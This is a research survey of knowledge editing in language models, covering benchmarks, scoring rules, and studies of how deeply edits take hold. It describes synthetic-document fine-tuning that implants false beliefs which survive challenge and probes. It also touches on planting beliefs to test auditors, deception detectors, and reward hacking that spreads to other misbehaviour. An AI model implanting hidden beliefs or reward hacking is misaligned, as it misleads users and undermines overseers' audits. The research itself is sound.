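On HalluEditBench, FT-M corrected only about 60 percent of the errors of Llama2-7B and Mistral, and MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount. Huang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the older results may be unreliable. They are probably right, but the models' prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because a method that scores 100 percent on zsRE has also corrected every question the model got wrong beforehand. The drop to 60 percent must come from something else, such as harder facts or different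 scoring. A cleaner test would use one dataset and one scoring rule, and report separate results for questions the model got right and wrong before editing. Yang and colleagues did part of this by reporting accuracy on the QAEdit questions that a model had failed.

GRACE was the best method at correcting answers to the original questions, followed by placing the new fact in the prompt. Neither method changes the model's weights. But GRACE made the models worse than before at other forms of the same question, such as multiple choice. On Llama3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and prompting changed more than 60 percent of the answers that should have stayed the same. Most methods also lowered accuracy on questions that required further reasoning from the corrected fact.

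The models answered some of the other question forms correctly even before editing. Some of these answers may have been lucky, since yes-or-no questions are easy to guess, but the result fits the earlier finding that errors are unstable. An editor should ask a question in several ways before deciding that a model holds a false belief.

HalluEditBench also mixes updates with revisions. Its main example replaces Ilya Sutskever with Jakub Pachocki as OpenAI's chief scientist, which is an update because Sutskever once held the job. Other edits correct answers that were never true, so they are revisions. Anyone using this dataset would have to separate the two kinds first.

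Finding errors gets harder as models improve. Hase and colleagues point out that the remaining errors are on difficult questions, where reliable answers are hardest to obtain and consequences are hardest to work out. They also consider planting errors in a model and then correcting them, but the results could depend too much on the planting method.

### Events after the training cutoff

Another source of facts is news from after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Hase and colleagues call this promising. The model can't know the new answer, and test writers can look up the real consequences of the news instead of imagining what would follow from a false fact. But Hase and colleagues caution that learning news may not resemble correcting an old misunderstanding. News consists mostly of updates, so a benchmark built from it measures little about revision.

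Such datasets also age quickly. By 2026 an unedited Qwen model could answer most of the two-step questions in MQuAKE's set of real changes. Thede and colleagues tried to solve this with WikiBigEdit, which compares successive copies of Wikidata and can keep producing new questions automatically. The first version has 506,035 questions from changes between February and July 2024.

However, a database entry can be new or recently changed even when the fact it records is old. One WikiBigEdit question asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. Someone added or altered the entry in 2024, but a model could have been trained on the answer from another source years earlier. Only 10,409 of the questions, about 2 percent, come with dates that would let an editor check whether the fact itself is recent. Before editing, the models tested failed on 82 percent of the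 questions, so the other 18 percent needed no edit.

Explicit dates make the check possible. For the dated benchmark behind PRISM Edit, Huang and colleagues used a script to confirm that every new answer took effect after 1 January 2023 and that its dates didn't overlap with the old answer's. They also inspected 1,000 records by hand. An editor still has to compare the date with each model's cutoff, because a fact from 2024 is new to some models but not others.

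Invented events avoid the problem of ageing. Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of fictional elections, disasters and tournaments set between 2030 and 2035, including a Typhoon Kael that hits Japan. These events don't contradict what a model already knows. By contrast, one MQuAKE edit moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, which makes it unclear who could win the next European football championship. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* similarly replaces real people in MQuAKE's edits with fictional ones the models can't know.

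Zheng and colleagues had to edit about 35 percent of their invented entities by hand to make them consistent. When Llama-3.1-8B received the relevant facts as context, it declined to answer 72.5 percent of the time, perhaps partly because the questions were about future years. Most importantly, a new typhoon has no old answer to replace. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a model can learn something new, so it can't substitute for a test on known errors.

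### A checklist for each item

A language model can do some of the checking. For *CRANE* (2026), which edits models that handle both images and text, Gemini-2.5-Flash rewrote questions that contained false assumptions and removed reasoning steps that were wrong, far-fetched or ambiguous. Automatic removal can also discard useful questions, because an ambiguous question can test whether the model's answer acknowledges that it lacks the necessary information. An editor can go through the following checks in order.

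1. Check that the fact has one clear meaning. Rewrite a vague claim with a definition and a date, and attribute an opinion to a named source. Discard the item if neither works.
2. Look for other true answers. If there are any, rewrite the request to state whether the new answer joins them or replaces them.
3. Ask the unedited model the question in several wordings. For a test of error correction, accept the item only if the model is consistently wrong. For a test of learning news, confirm that the event happened after the model's cutoff.
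4. Read each test question without looking at the triples behind it. Rewrite it if it leaves out a step.
5. Work out every answer again with the whole batch of edits applied. Correct the key where the answer has changed, and discard one of any two edits that directly contradict each other.
6. Give two people the request, the kind of change it reports and the facts held fixed, and ask them to answer separately. Accept the question if they agree. If one has made a mistake, correct it. If both answers are consistent with everything they received, either add the missing information to the request or mark the question as undetermined, and don't penalise the model for choosing one of those answers or for replying that it can't tell.

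## Deciding what counts as a changed belief

An edited model can answer every question on a well-checked test correctly and still give the old answer when a user asks in an unusual way. Some researchers conclude that such a model never believed the new fact. Whether they are right depends partly on what a language model is. Hase and colleagues discuss whether it is an agent with its own beliefs, a simulator of many speakers, or a database.

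### Agents, simulators and databases

Suppose someone edits a model to reflect that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome. The edited model answers "Rome" when a user asks where the tower is, but suggests a train to Paris when the user wants to visit it.

If the model is an agent, its beliefs should guide everything it does, so the itinerary shows that it holds the new belief only partly or not at all. The best argument for treating the model as an agent is that, after a chatbot learns to imitate text, developers use human feedback to reward it for answers that are true and consistent with each other. Hase and colleagues cite arguments that this training is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own, though they note that models are still much less coherent than people.

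On the simulator view, a model is trained on text by many authors who disagree, so to predict the next word it has to infer what kind of author is writing. Hase and colleagues quote Andreas, who proposed this view, as saying that "beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". An edit request is then incomplete until it specifies whose beliefs should change. An edit may change what the model writes as an encyclopedia but not what it writes as a travel agent. An editor would presumably want every well-informed speaker today to place the tower in Rome. But a model should still write "Paris" when it continues a guidebook from 1950 or writes dialogue for a character who has missed the news. Writing "Rome" in those texts would make the model look more thoroughly edited, but it would simulate the speakers less accurately.

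A database does not itself aim to be truthful or consistent. The best argument for treating a model as a database is that people use it like one. Hase and colleagues point to signs that chatbots are replacing search engines, and users of a search tool expect its owner to keep the contents in order. If two entries disagree, the owner should have changed both. On this view, the train to Paris is a missing edit, and editing succeeds when every query on the owner's list returns the listed answer. JNO's tests fit this view well, because they gave each method the related facts along with the edit.

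The same bad itinerary could therefore come from the editing method, from the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or from accurate imitation of some speaker. Hase and colleagues warn that we can't tell which from a failure to generalise. On any of the three views, it helps to run the same test on a fact the model learned in ordinary training. If the model handles that fact just as badly, the edit is probably not the cause.

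### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares edits to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. An editing method looks for a small change that produces the new answer, but that goal doesn't require the answer to depend on the rest of the sentence.

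To test this, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using nine locate-then-edit methods. One edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the same prompt ending in "is not". In a second set of edits, they installed the negated sentence, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and tested the same two prompts. The table shows the percentage of Llama's answers that exactly matched the edit's target, here "English", after edits with MEMIT.

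| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

If the model had understood the edits, the figures in the second and fourth columns would be close to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. That conclusion is too strong for Wiki-Counterfact, where Llama gave the new answer after "is not" only 4 to 8 percent of the time for all nine methods. Under the looser scoring rule, though, it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 76 to 81 percent of the same prompts.

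The larger problem is that Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited model completes the negated prompts. If it usually outputs "French" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", then it already completes prompts about facts learned in training as if "not" weren't there. An edited model that outputs "English" there would be handling the new fact the same way as an old one.

The design of these methods makes this explanation plausible. They look up the new answer by the subject's name, and models of this kind process text from left to right, so the internal state at "Darrieux" can't depend on the words that follow it. The two prompts therefore retrieve the same value, and the later layers have to handle "not", as they do for every other fact.

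The results in the last column are harder to defend. The edit was the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English. The model already believed this, but after the edit it usually gave English as her mother tongue. An unedited model would presumably have answered French. In these cases the method had linked the subject to the object regardless of the words between them, which is strong evidence for Liu and colleagues' suspicion.

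In their other test, they ask the edited model whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true. After MEMIT edits from Multi-CounterFact, Llama answered "true" 64.6 percent of the time and Qwen 37.3 percent, although both gave the new answer to the original prompt more than 93 percent of the time. On MQuAKE, Llama answered "true" 32.8 percent of the time and Qwen 14.9 percent. The edited model in Hase and colleagues' artificial world failed the same way.

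The scoring makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model classified as true both before and after the edit, since these don't show that the edit did anything. But they counted statements that changed from "true" to "false" as failures. A statement that the model already classified as true could therefore lower the score but never raise it. It would be fairer to leave out every statement that the model classified as true before the edit.

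The prompt also describes the model as a strict fact-checker. On the agent view this shouldn't matter, because a belief should survive a request for a careful check. On the simulator view, the prompt introduces a new speaker, whose job is to reject claims like the false ones in these datasets. Repeating the test with true news would help separate the two explanations, because a good fact-checker should accept it.

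### Offering the old answer as a choice

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, test whether an edited model chooses the new answer over its original one. They record the unedited model's answer to a zsRE question, edit in the dataset's correct answer, and then ask the question again as multiple choice with both answers as options. In some versions, the model can also choose "uncertain". If a model writes the new answer when given no options but doesn't choose it from the list, they call this surface compliance.

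Their main experiments used 1,000 questions and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also tested how easily short passages could sway the model's choice. The passages supported the old answer, supported the new one, or were about something else. The first column of figures shows how often the model's free answer exactly matched the new answer, and the others show how often it chose that answer. All figures are percentages.

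| | Free answer | Choice, no passage | Choice, old answer supported | Choice, new answer supported | Choice, irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 17.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 69.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 21.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 20.0 |

AlphaEdit mostly passes the basic test. RLEdit scores almost as well as AlphaEdit on free answers, but when given a choice of answers, it picks the new one about as often as the unedited model does. Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit chose the new answer less often than the unedited model, but in these figures they chose it slightly more often. The large gap between these two methods and AlphaEdit is safer to rely on than their small difference from the unedited model.

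Gu and colleagues take the gap between free answers and multiple-choice answers as evidence that some methods never changed the model's memory. But choosing from a list is only one kind of behaviour, and there is no obvious reason to treat it as the model's real belief. Even the unedited model chose the correct answer over its own earlier one a third of the time, so many of its original answers were weak. On the database view, a multiple-choice question is one more type of query, and an owner whose users never send such queries could ignore the result.

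The passages had a bigger effect than most of the edits. Passages supporting the new answer brought all four models to about 90 percent, while those supporting the old answer brought AlphaEdit down to 5.9 percent, below the unedited model's score. The passages weren't always good evidence. The unedited model wrote them to justify its own answers, and one describes the asteroid 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope discovered by someone called Aubert. Llama's answers evidently depend heavily on the text in the prompt, so the results with passages measure that dependence as well as the depth of the edit.

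### Prompts that bring back the old answer

Other prompts can bring back an old answer without giving any reason to believe it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, put one of three texts before the edited prompt: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated many times, or a question that mentions the old fact. For example, after editing a model to say that Tim Cook works for the BBC, they repeat the word "Apple" ten times before the prompt "Tim Cook is employed by". They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the prompt alone but the old answer when one of these texts comes before it.

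They tested seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models. After AlphaEdit changed facts from CounterFact in Llama, the model gave the new answer to every plain prompt. But it returned to the old answer on 72.5 percent of prompts with the Wikipedia summary, 68.2 percent with the repeated answer and 34.5 percent with the question. With MEND, all three rates were between 33 and 36 percent. AlphaEdit was the best of Gu and colleagues' three methods at making the model choose the new answer, but it was among the worst in this study. The two studies made different numbers of edits, but the results still suggest that the tests don't measure a single property called depth.

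The rates are also a poor guide to how often edits fail in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues built the test set by editing models with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping only prompts that had already brought back an old answer. The rates are useful for comparing methods on these difficult cases, but a user who mentions Apple wouldn't necessarily undo the edit 72.5 percent of the time.

To explain the effect, Xie and colleagues looked for attention heads whose output favoured the old answer. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text. When they switched off the most prominent of these heads in Llama after ROME edits, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57.2 to 35.6 percent, and that of the new answer rose from 16.5 to 20.7 percent. They conclude that these heads contain the original knowledge, but some of the heads might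 instead be copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Repeating "Google" ten times in the prompt would test this, because Google was never the stored answer. If the edited model then said that Cook worked for Google, copying would explain much of the result.

This is a clear failure on the agent view, since hearing a company's name ten times is no reason to change one's mind about who works there. It is less surprising on the simulator view, because a name that appears ten times in a row in a real document is quite likely to appear again, and a model that predicts text should give it a high probability.

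### Measuring the depth of a belief

All of these studies used methods that make small, quick changes for one triple at a time. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared one such method with a much larger intervention and used a wider range of tests. It defines belief depth as how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. Researchers can use this definition without first agreeing on whether models have beliefs.

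They measured generality, robustness and internal representation. To test generality, they gave the model tasks in which the implanted fact matters only indirectly. When the fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, answering a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, argue against the fact for four turns. For internal representation, they checked whether the model's internal states for the implanted statement resembled those for true statements.

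They compared three ways of implanting a fact, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The first was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. They had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts and used the best. The second was AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on many invented documents written as if the fact were true.

SDF begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. The description includes background, supporting reasons and likely consequences, so it settles some of the questions that a triple leaves open. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length. A language model then proposes types of documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, comes up with ideas for each type, writes the documents, and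 revises them once. For each fact, this produces about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and costs about $80.

Slocum and colleagues mix these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and train the model on the mixture with LoRA, as if it were still learning from general text. Each invented document starts with a short marker that the model isn't trained to produce. The marker serves as a cue for when to mention the fact. Without the marker and the web pages, the model mentions the fact too often in unrelated conversations.

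The variety of the documents matters a great deal. When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 rewordings of the description instead, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the indirect ones. Direct questions alone, even in many wordings, therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of training.

### Which facts took hold

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, which they sorted into four groups by plausibility. The results below are for SDF. The last column reports a strict test of internal representation on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

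| Kind of fact | Example | Behaviour after training | Strict internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held in tasks and under challenge | Looked like true facts in every case |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held in tasks and under challenge | Looked like true facts in three of five cases |
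| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Detectably different |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under challenge | Detectably different |

System prompts also worked well in the indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It sometimes installed only part of the story, and using more rewordings of each claim didn't help. This comparison disadvantages AlphaEdit, which was designed for short facts, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single sentences, such as one about the exact vote on a Kansas abortion amendment. Hase and colleagues recommend comparing editing methods at equal compute, but training on 20 million tokens takes far more compute than AlphaEdit normally uses.

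The first row is also weaker evidence than it looks. For events after the cutoff, Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted the claim that it hadn't happened. The unedited model already tended to give that answer, so the training had little to change. The results for earlier events and subtle errors are stronger evidence, because there the model had learned something different.

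Longer reasoning didn't undo the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues used SDF on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. Its reasoning switched between the false claim and the true one in at most 10 percent of cases. One answer included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F. The beliefs could depend on the kind of question, though. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

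The internal tests use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. For a state $h$, a probe estimates the probability that a statement is true as

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{T}h + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Slocum and colleagues first trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements. After SDF, it classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same after a system prompt, even though those beliefs collapsed under challenge. A positive result on this probe is therefore not enough to show a deep belief.

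The strict test checks for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and added 20 facts they had not implanted for comparison. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but Slocum and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the model disbelieves them. The invented documents use more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that style.

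*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to check an implanted belief in the same way as any other belief, so the model might still be playing a role or responding to the context. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. When they openly instructed a model to pretend a fact was true, it gave up the pretence under scrutiny, whereas the SDF models usually kept to the implanted fact. This shows that SDF differs from that kind of pretending, though the model could also have learned to play a more stubborn character.

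Newer work tries to get the same depth with fewer resources. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the facts in the system prompt, so that it learns to treat facts there as background knowledge. This works better than an ordinary prompt, but the model abandons these beliefs more easily in long arguments than beliefs from standard SDF.

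### Whether training can amount to revising a belief

Even if a model has beliefs, the usual way of editing may have little to do with revising them. Hase and colleagues ask why a few training steps that make "Cowboy Carter" more probable should lead a model to revise its other beliefs about Beyoncé. If models can hold coherent beliefs, some setting of the weights should represent the properly revised set, but a few steps towards one answer are not guaranteed to reach it. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model how to revise beliefs either, because the text and human ratings stay fixed, so the model never has to take in news about a changing world.

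SDF weakens the broadest version of this argument because it also trains the model to predict the next token, yet the resulting changes affect oven code and maintenance budgets. The argument still holds for small edits, and a belief can spread widely without the change being rational. By Bayes' rule, a document makes a claim more credible only if the document is more likely to exist when the claim is true than when it is false. A document that says its own content is false doesn't meet that condition, so reading it shouldn't strengthen the belief.

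Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A stronger version also listed the false parts. Both notices weakened belief in the blatantly false claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. The original model could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, so it either didn't use that ability during training or used it without any effect on what it learned.

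The probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer predicted fairly well how strongly SDF would implant it, with $r^2$ values near 0.6 on most measures. The models' responses therefore appeared to depend on how plausible a claim was, but only weakly on who was making it.

Other evidence suggests that models can learn which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that during fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from data that has been useful for predicting other data. Hase and colleagues think this could be a sign that models can already revise beliefs, and that new editing methods might use this ability.

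Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect by rewriting their documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, but this made no clear difference. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied sources whose reliability the model could learn from the training data, whereas Slocum and colleagues changed only how respectable the sources looked. A more direct test would be to train a model on two invented newspapers, one usually right and one usually wrong, and then have each report a different new fact. If the model learned more from the reliable newspaper, an editor could present real corrections as that newspaper's reports.

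A warning did work when Slocum and colleagues put it in the system prompt of the training conversations, calling the facts false and telling the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer expressed the belief. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The simulator view explains this result well, since the model had learned what one character would say.

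### How deep an edit needs to go

These experiments show that many edits change the answer to a prompt without changing much else. Whether such an edit has failed depends on what it is for. A shop that changes its opening hours needs a chatbot that gives the new hours however the question is worded, and doesn't go back to the old ones when a customer mentions them. Xie and colleagues' prompts are a good test of this. It hardly matters whether the chatbot would also revise its estimate of the shop's electricity bill.

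A corrected drug dose needs broader tests, because a doctor might never ask for the dose directly but might ask the model to write a treatment plan or a program that calculates doses. So Slocum and colleagues' indirect tasks are more important here than another set of reworded questions. When researchers plant a false belief to see whether auditors can find it, even the strict probe matters, because a detectable trace could make the belief too easy to find.

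Resistance to challenge isn't always good. In the debates, Claude was right and the edited model was wrong, so a more reasonable model would have changed its mind more often. The statement in the prompt that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false is also evidence, and a model that trusted the operator should become less confident after reading it. A fair test of depth would repeat the debates with true facts the model learned in ordinary training, to check whether it defends the implanted claims about as firmly. An editor making a real correction also wants the model to keep its answer against bad arguments and give it up for good ones, and a single robustness score can't distinguish the two cases.

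An edit may pass belief tests and still not achieve its purpose. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues on models trained with SDF to hold certain beliefs about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training tasks are scored. Rewarding such cheating during training can make a model misbehave in other ways too, and the implanted beliefs did not prevent this. One of the tests checked whether the model rated its own cheating more favourably, which is closer to the edit's purpose than a question about facts.

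Changing a belief more deeply also causes problems. Before Slocum and colleagues added the marker and the web pages, a model with a false belief about the drug Relyvrio would bring it up when a user wanted help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. AlphaEdit, the best of Gu and colleagues' three methods at changing the model's choices, also disturbed unrelated answers the most, and its scores on general benchmarks fell as the number of edits grew. Hase and colleagues similarly say that agents shouldn't put so much effort into keeping their beliefs consistent that they neglect their other goals.

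Some owners will need to reverse an edit later. Gu and colleagues installed 1,000 correct answers, replaced them with false ones, and then installed the correct ones again. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the correct answer 79.4 percent of the time after the first round but only 56.8 percent after the third. For an owner whose facts change often, testing repeated edits would be more useful than debating the first one.

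## Scoring the answers and explaining a failure

Even with sound questions and an agreed answer key, an editor needs a rule to decide whether an output matches the key. The same output can pass under one rule and fail under another, so choosing a rule also means choosing what counts as a successful edit.

### One answer under five rules

The benchmark QAEdit includes the question "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" The correct answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. Suppose a model answers "Albert Einstein" before an edit and "Wilhelm Wien, not Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" after it. The new answer is also wrong, because Wien won ten years later. The table shows how five common rules could score it if each word counts as one token.

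| Scoring rule | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | The model's top choice for each word, given the correct earlier words | 2 of 3 |
| Free generation, cut to the key's length | "Wilhelm Wien, not" | 1 of 3 |
| Probability comparison | Whether "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" is now more probable than "Albert Einstein" | pass |
| String matching | Whether the key appears anywhere in the output | pass |
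| Judging model | The whole output | fail |

Normally a model writes one token at a time, choosing each one based on the question and the tokens it has already written. Liu and colleagues explain in their study of locality that under teacher forcing, the evaluator instead appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once. The model then predicts each answer token from the question and the correct earlier tokens. This is useful in training, but in a test it reveals part of the answer. Here the model gets "Wilhelm" right and then predicts "Wien", but the evaluator has supplied "Conrad", which makes "Röntgen" easy to predict.

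The probability comparison ignores Wien, and string matching ignores the word "not". A judging model is a second language model that is given the question, the key and the output, so it should detect both. The other rules can still be useful. For example, a researcher studying where a model stores facts might prefer the probability comparison because it can detect a small shift towards the new answer. But only the judging model scores the whole reply, which is what people who use a chatbot read.

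### Why 96 percent became 38.5

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, which has 19,249 items, from three existing question collections (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA). GPT-4 wrote the rewordings. The team used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers, one edit at a time.

The 38.5 percent success rate for Llama-2-7B is an average across editing methods whose results differ widely. The fine-tuning method FT-M succeeded 61.1 percent of the time and ROME 58.5 percent, but WISE succeeded only 21.6 percent of the time and GRACE 1.2 percent. Without WISE and GRACE, the average would be 52 percent.

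Little of the drop from the roughly 96 percent reported in earlier papers comes from the new questions. Under the older scoring, the methods averaged 95.6 percent on both QAEdit and zsRE across three models. Under the new scoring, they averaged 38.9 percent on QAEdit and 43.8 percent on zsRE. Changing the scoring therefore lowered the average by more than 50 points on each dataset, while the gap between the two datasets was only about five points.

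The two evaluations differ in four ways, which Yang and colleagues tested separately on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table arranges their results so that each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it. All figures are percentages.

| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, share of tokens correct | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
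| Task instructions added | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| Free generation, cut to the key's length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Judging model instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Output runs to a natural stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

In this order, dropping teacher forcing lowers the average by 19 points. With the bare question, the drop is only four points, probably because the model is answering the exact prompt it learned and makes few early mistakes. Yang and colleagues name teacher forcing and cutting the output as the two largest sources of inflated scores. Cutting has the larger effect in their figures, where letting the output continue lowers scores by 20 points with instructions and 61 without.

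The extra text takes several forms. One model gave Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with the expected "April 1st", but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The second reply is false, but a reader of the first would still learn who won the prize. An evaluation could therefore score the initial answer separately from the rest of the reply. It should also apply the same stopping rule to questions the unedited model already answers correctly, because a model that keeps generating text after every answer would lose points whatever the edit did.

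GRACE falls the furthest because it uses a stored edit only when the input is very close to the one used to make the edit, and the added instructions change the input. This may be why it did best on the original questions in HalluEditBench but almost never succeeds here.

### Successive edits

Stricter scoring explains only some of the failures. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 sequential edits, FT-M's success rate averaged 40.5 percent over the three models. They report an average of 9.3 percent for the other methods, but that figure includes FT-M. Without it, the average is below 3 percent. Even under the old, lenient scoring, ROME got no more than 11.4 percent on any model, so these low success rates reflect a real failure of the methods.

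In a smaller test, they used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits and rechecked the earlier batches after each new one. Later edits destroyed earlier ones, and each new batch was less successful than the last. FT-M had better results, but on Llama-3-8B it changed almost all the answers that should have stayed the same.

### Rankings that change with the rule

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that a stricter rule can change the ranking of methods as well as their scores, so the old scores may not be a reliable way to choose between methods. They compared two methods that change the model's weights with two that put the new facts in the prompt, making 16 edits at a time. These are the results for GPT-J on CounterFact, in percent.

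| Method | Teacher forcing | Probability comparison | String matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new facts in the prompt | 39.1 | 79.4 | 51.1 |
| Four retrieved facts in the prompt | 36.5 | 80.0 | 50.5 |
| MEMIT | 31.2 | 86.6 | 46.2 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.6 | 68.8 | 44.2 |
| No edit | 9.5 | 61.4 | 20.0 |

Of the four methods, MEMIT ranks first under the probability comparison, CounterFact's usual rule. It ranks third under string matching and last under teacher forcing. A paper that reported only the middle column would recommend a different method from one that reported only the first or the last.

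On RippleEdits, unedited GPT-J had the lowest score under teacher forcing (35.3 percent) and the highest under string matching (54.3 percent). RippleEdits includes questions whose answers should stay the same, and an unedited model passes those by design. Averaging them with the questions whose answers should change can therefore make leaving the model unedited look like the best method.

Scores also depend on batch size. With few edits, the prompt-based methods did better than MEMIT, especially on MQuAKE and RippleEdits. Beyond 64 edits, the full list of facts no longer fitted in the models' context windows, and the method that used the full list scored sharply lower on zsRE and CounterFact. Current models accept far longer prompts, so they would reach this limit at a larger batch size. LoRA's settings were tuned for batches of 16, which gave it an advantage at that size. Pohl and colleagues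 recommend testing several batch sizes.

They also checked string matching by hand on 200 questions. One prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with "Rome" as the expected answer. GPT-J described his career in the Italian parliament and then gave Rome as his birthplace, which counted as a match. In another, the expected answer was "lithium", and the program missed "Lithium" at the start of the reply because of its capital letter, matching only a later phrase about lithium salts. False matches were more common in outputs longer than about 30 tokens.

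A judging model can agree with human raters more or less often than string matching does. Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the raters on 90 to 96 percent of the outputs, depending on the dataset, compared with 88 to 92 percent for string matching. Mistral-7B agreed on only 63 to 76 percent. Before relying on a judge, an editor should therefore compare its ratings with people's on a sample of the outputs it will score.

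### What a perfect scorer would still get wrong

Better scoring can fix a misread output but not an ambiguous target. Suppose an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian and the answer key gives "Arabic" as his main language. A judge that compares outputs with the key perfectly will mark "English" wrong, but no scoring rule can determine which language the edit implies.

An editor can tell a scoring problem from an ambiguous target by showing people the request and the output without the answer key. If they disagree about which answer the output gives, the scoring needs work. If they agree that it gives "English" but disagree about whether it should, the target is ambiguous.

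An answer key can also be plainly wrong. One QAEdit item gives "Mary Kom" as the first woman nominated to India's upper house, although Rukmini Devi Arundale entered it in 1952, long before Kom was born. But most QAEdit questions are about the edited fact itself, where the right answer is seldom disputable. The benchmark's low scores are therefore evidence about scoring and editing methods, not about whether the consequences of edits are underspecified.

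### Finding the cause of a failed consequence test

Consequence tests can fail for both reasons, and for others. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. Suppose the edited model doesn't answer "Reed College" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. An editor can look for the cause in this order.

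1. Check that the question has a determined answer. "Reed College" is right only if Jobs's education is among the facts held fixed. If the request leaves that open, the model hasn't failed.
2. Read the whole output. If it gives the right answer in another form, correct the score.
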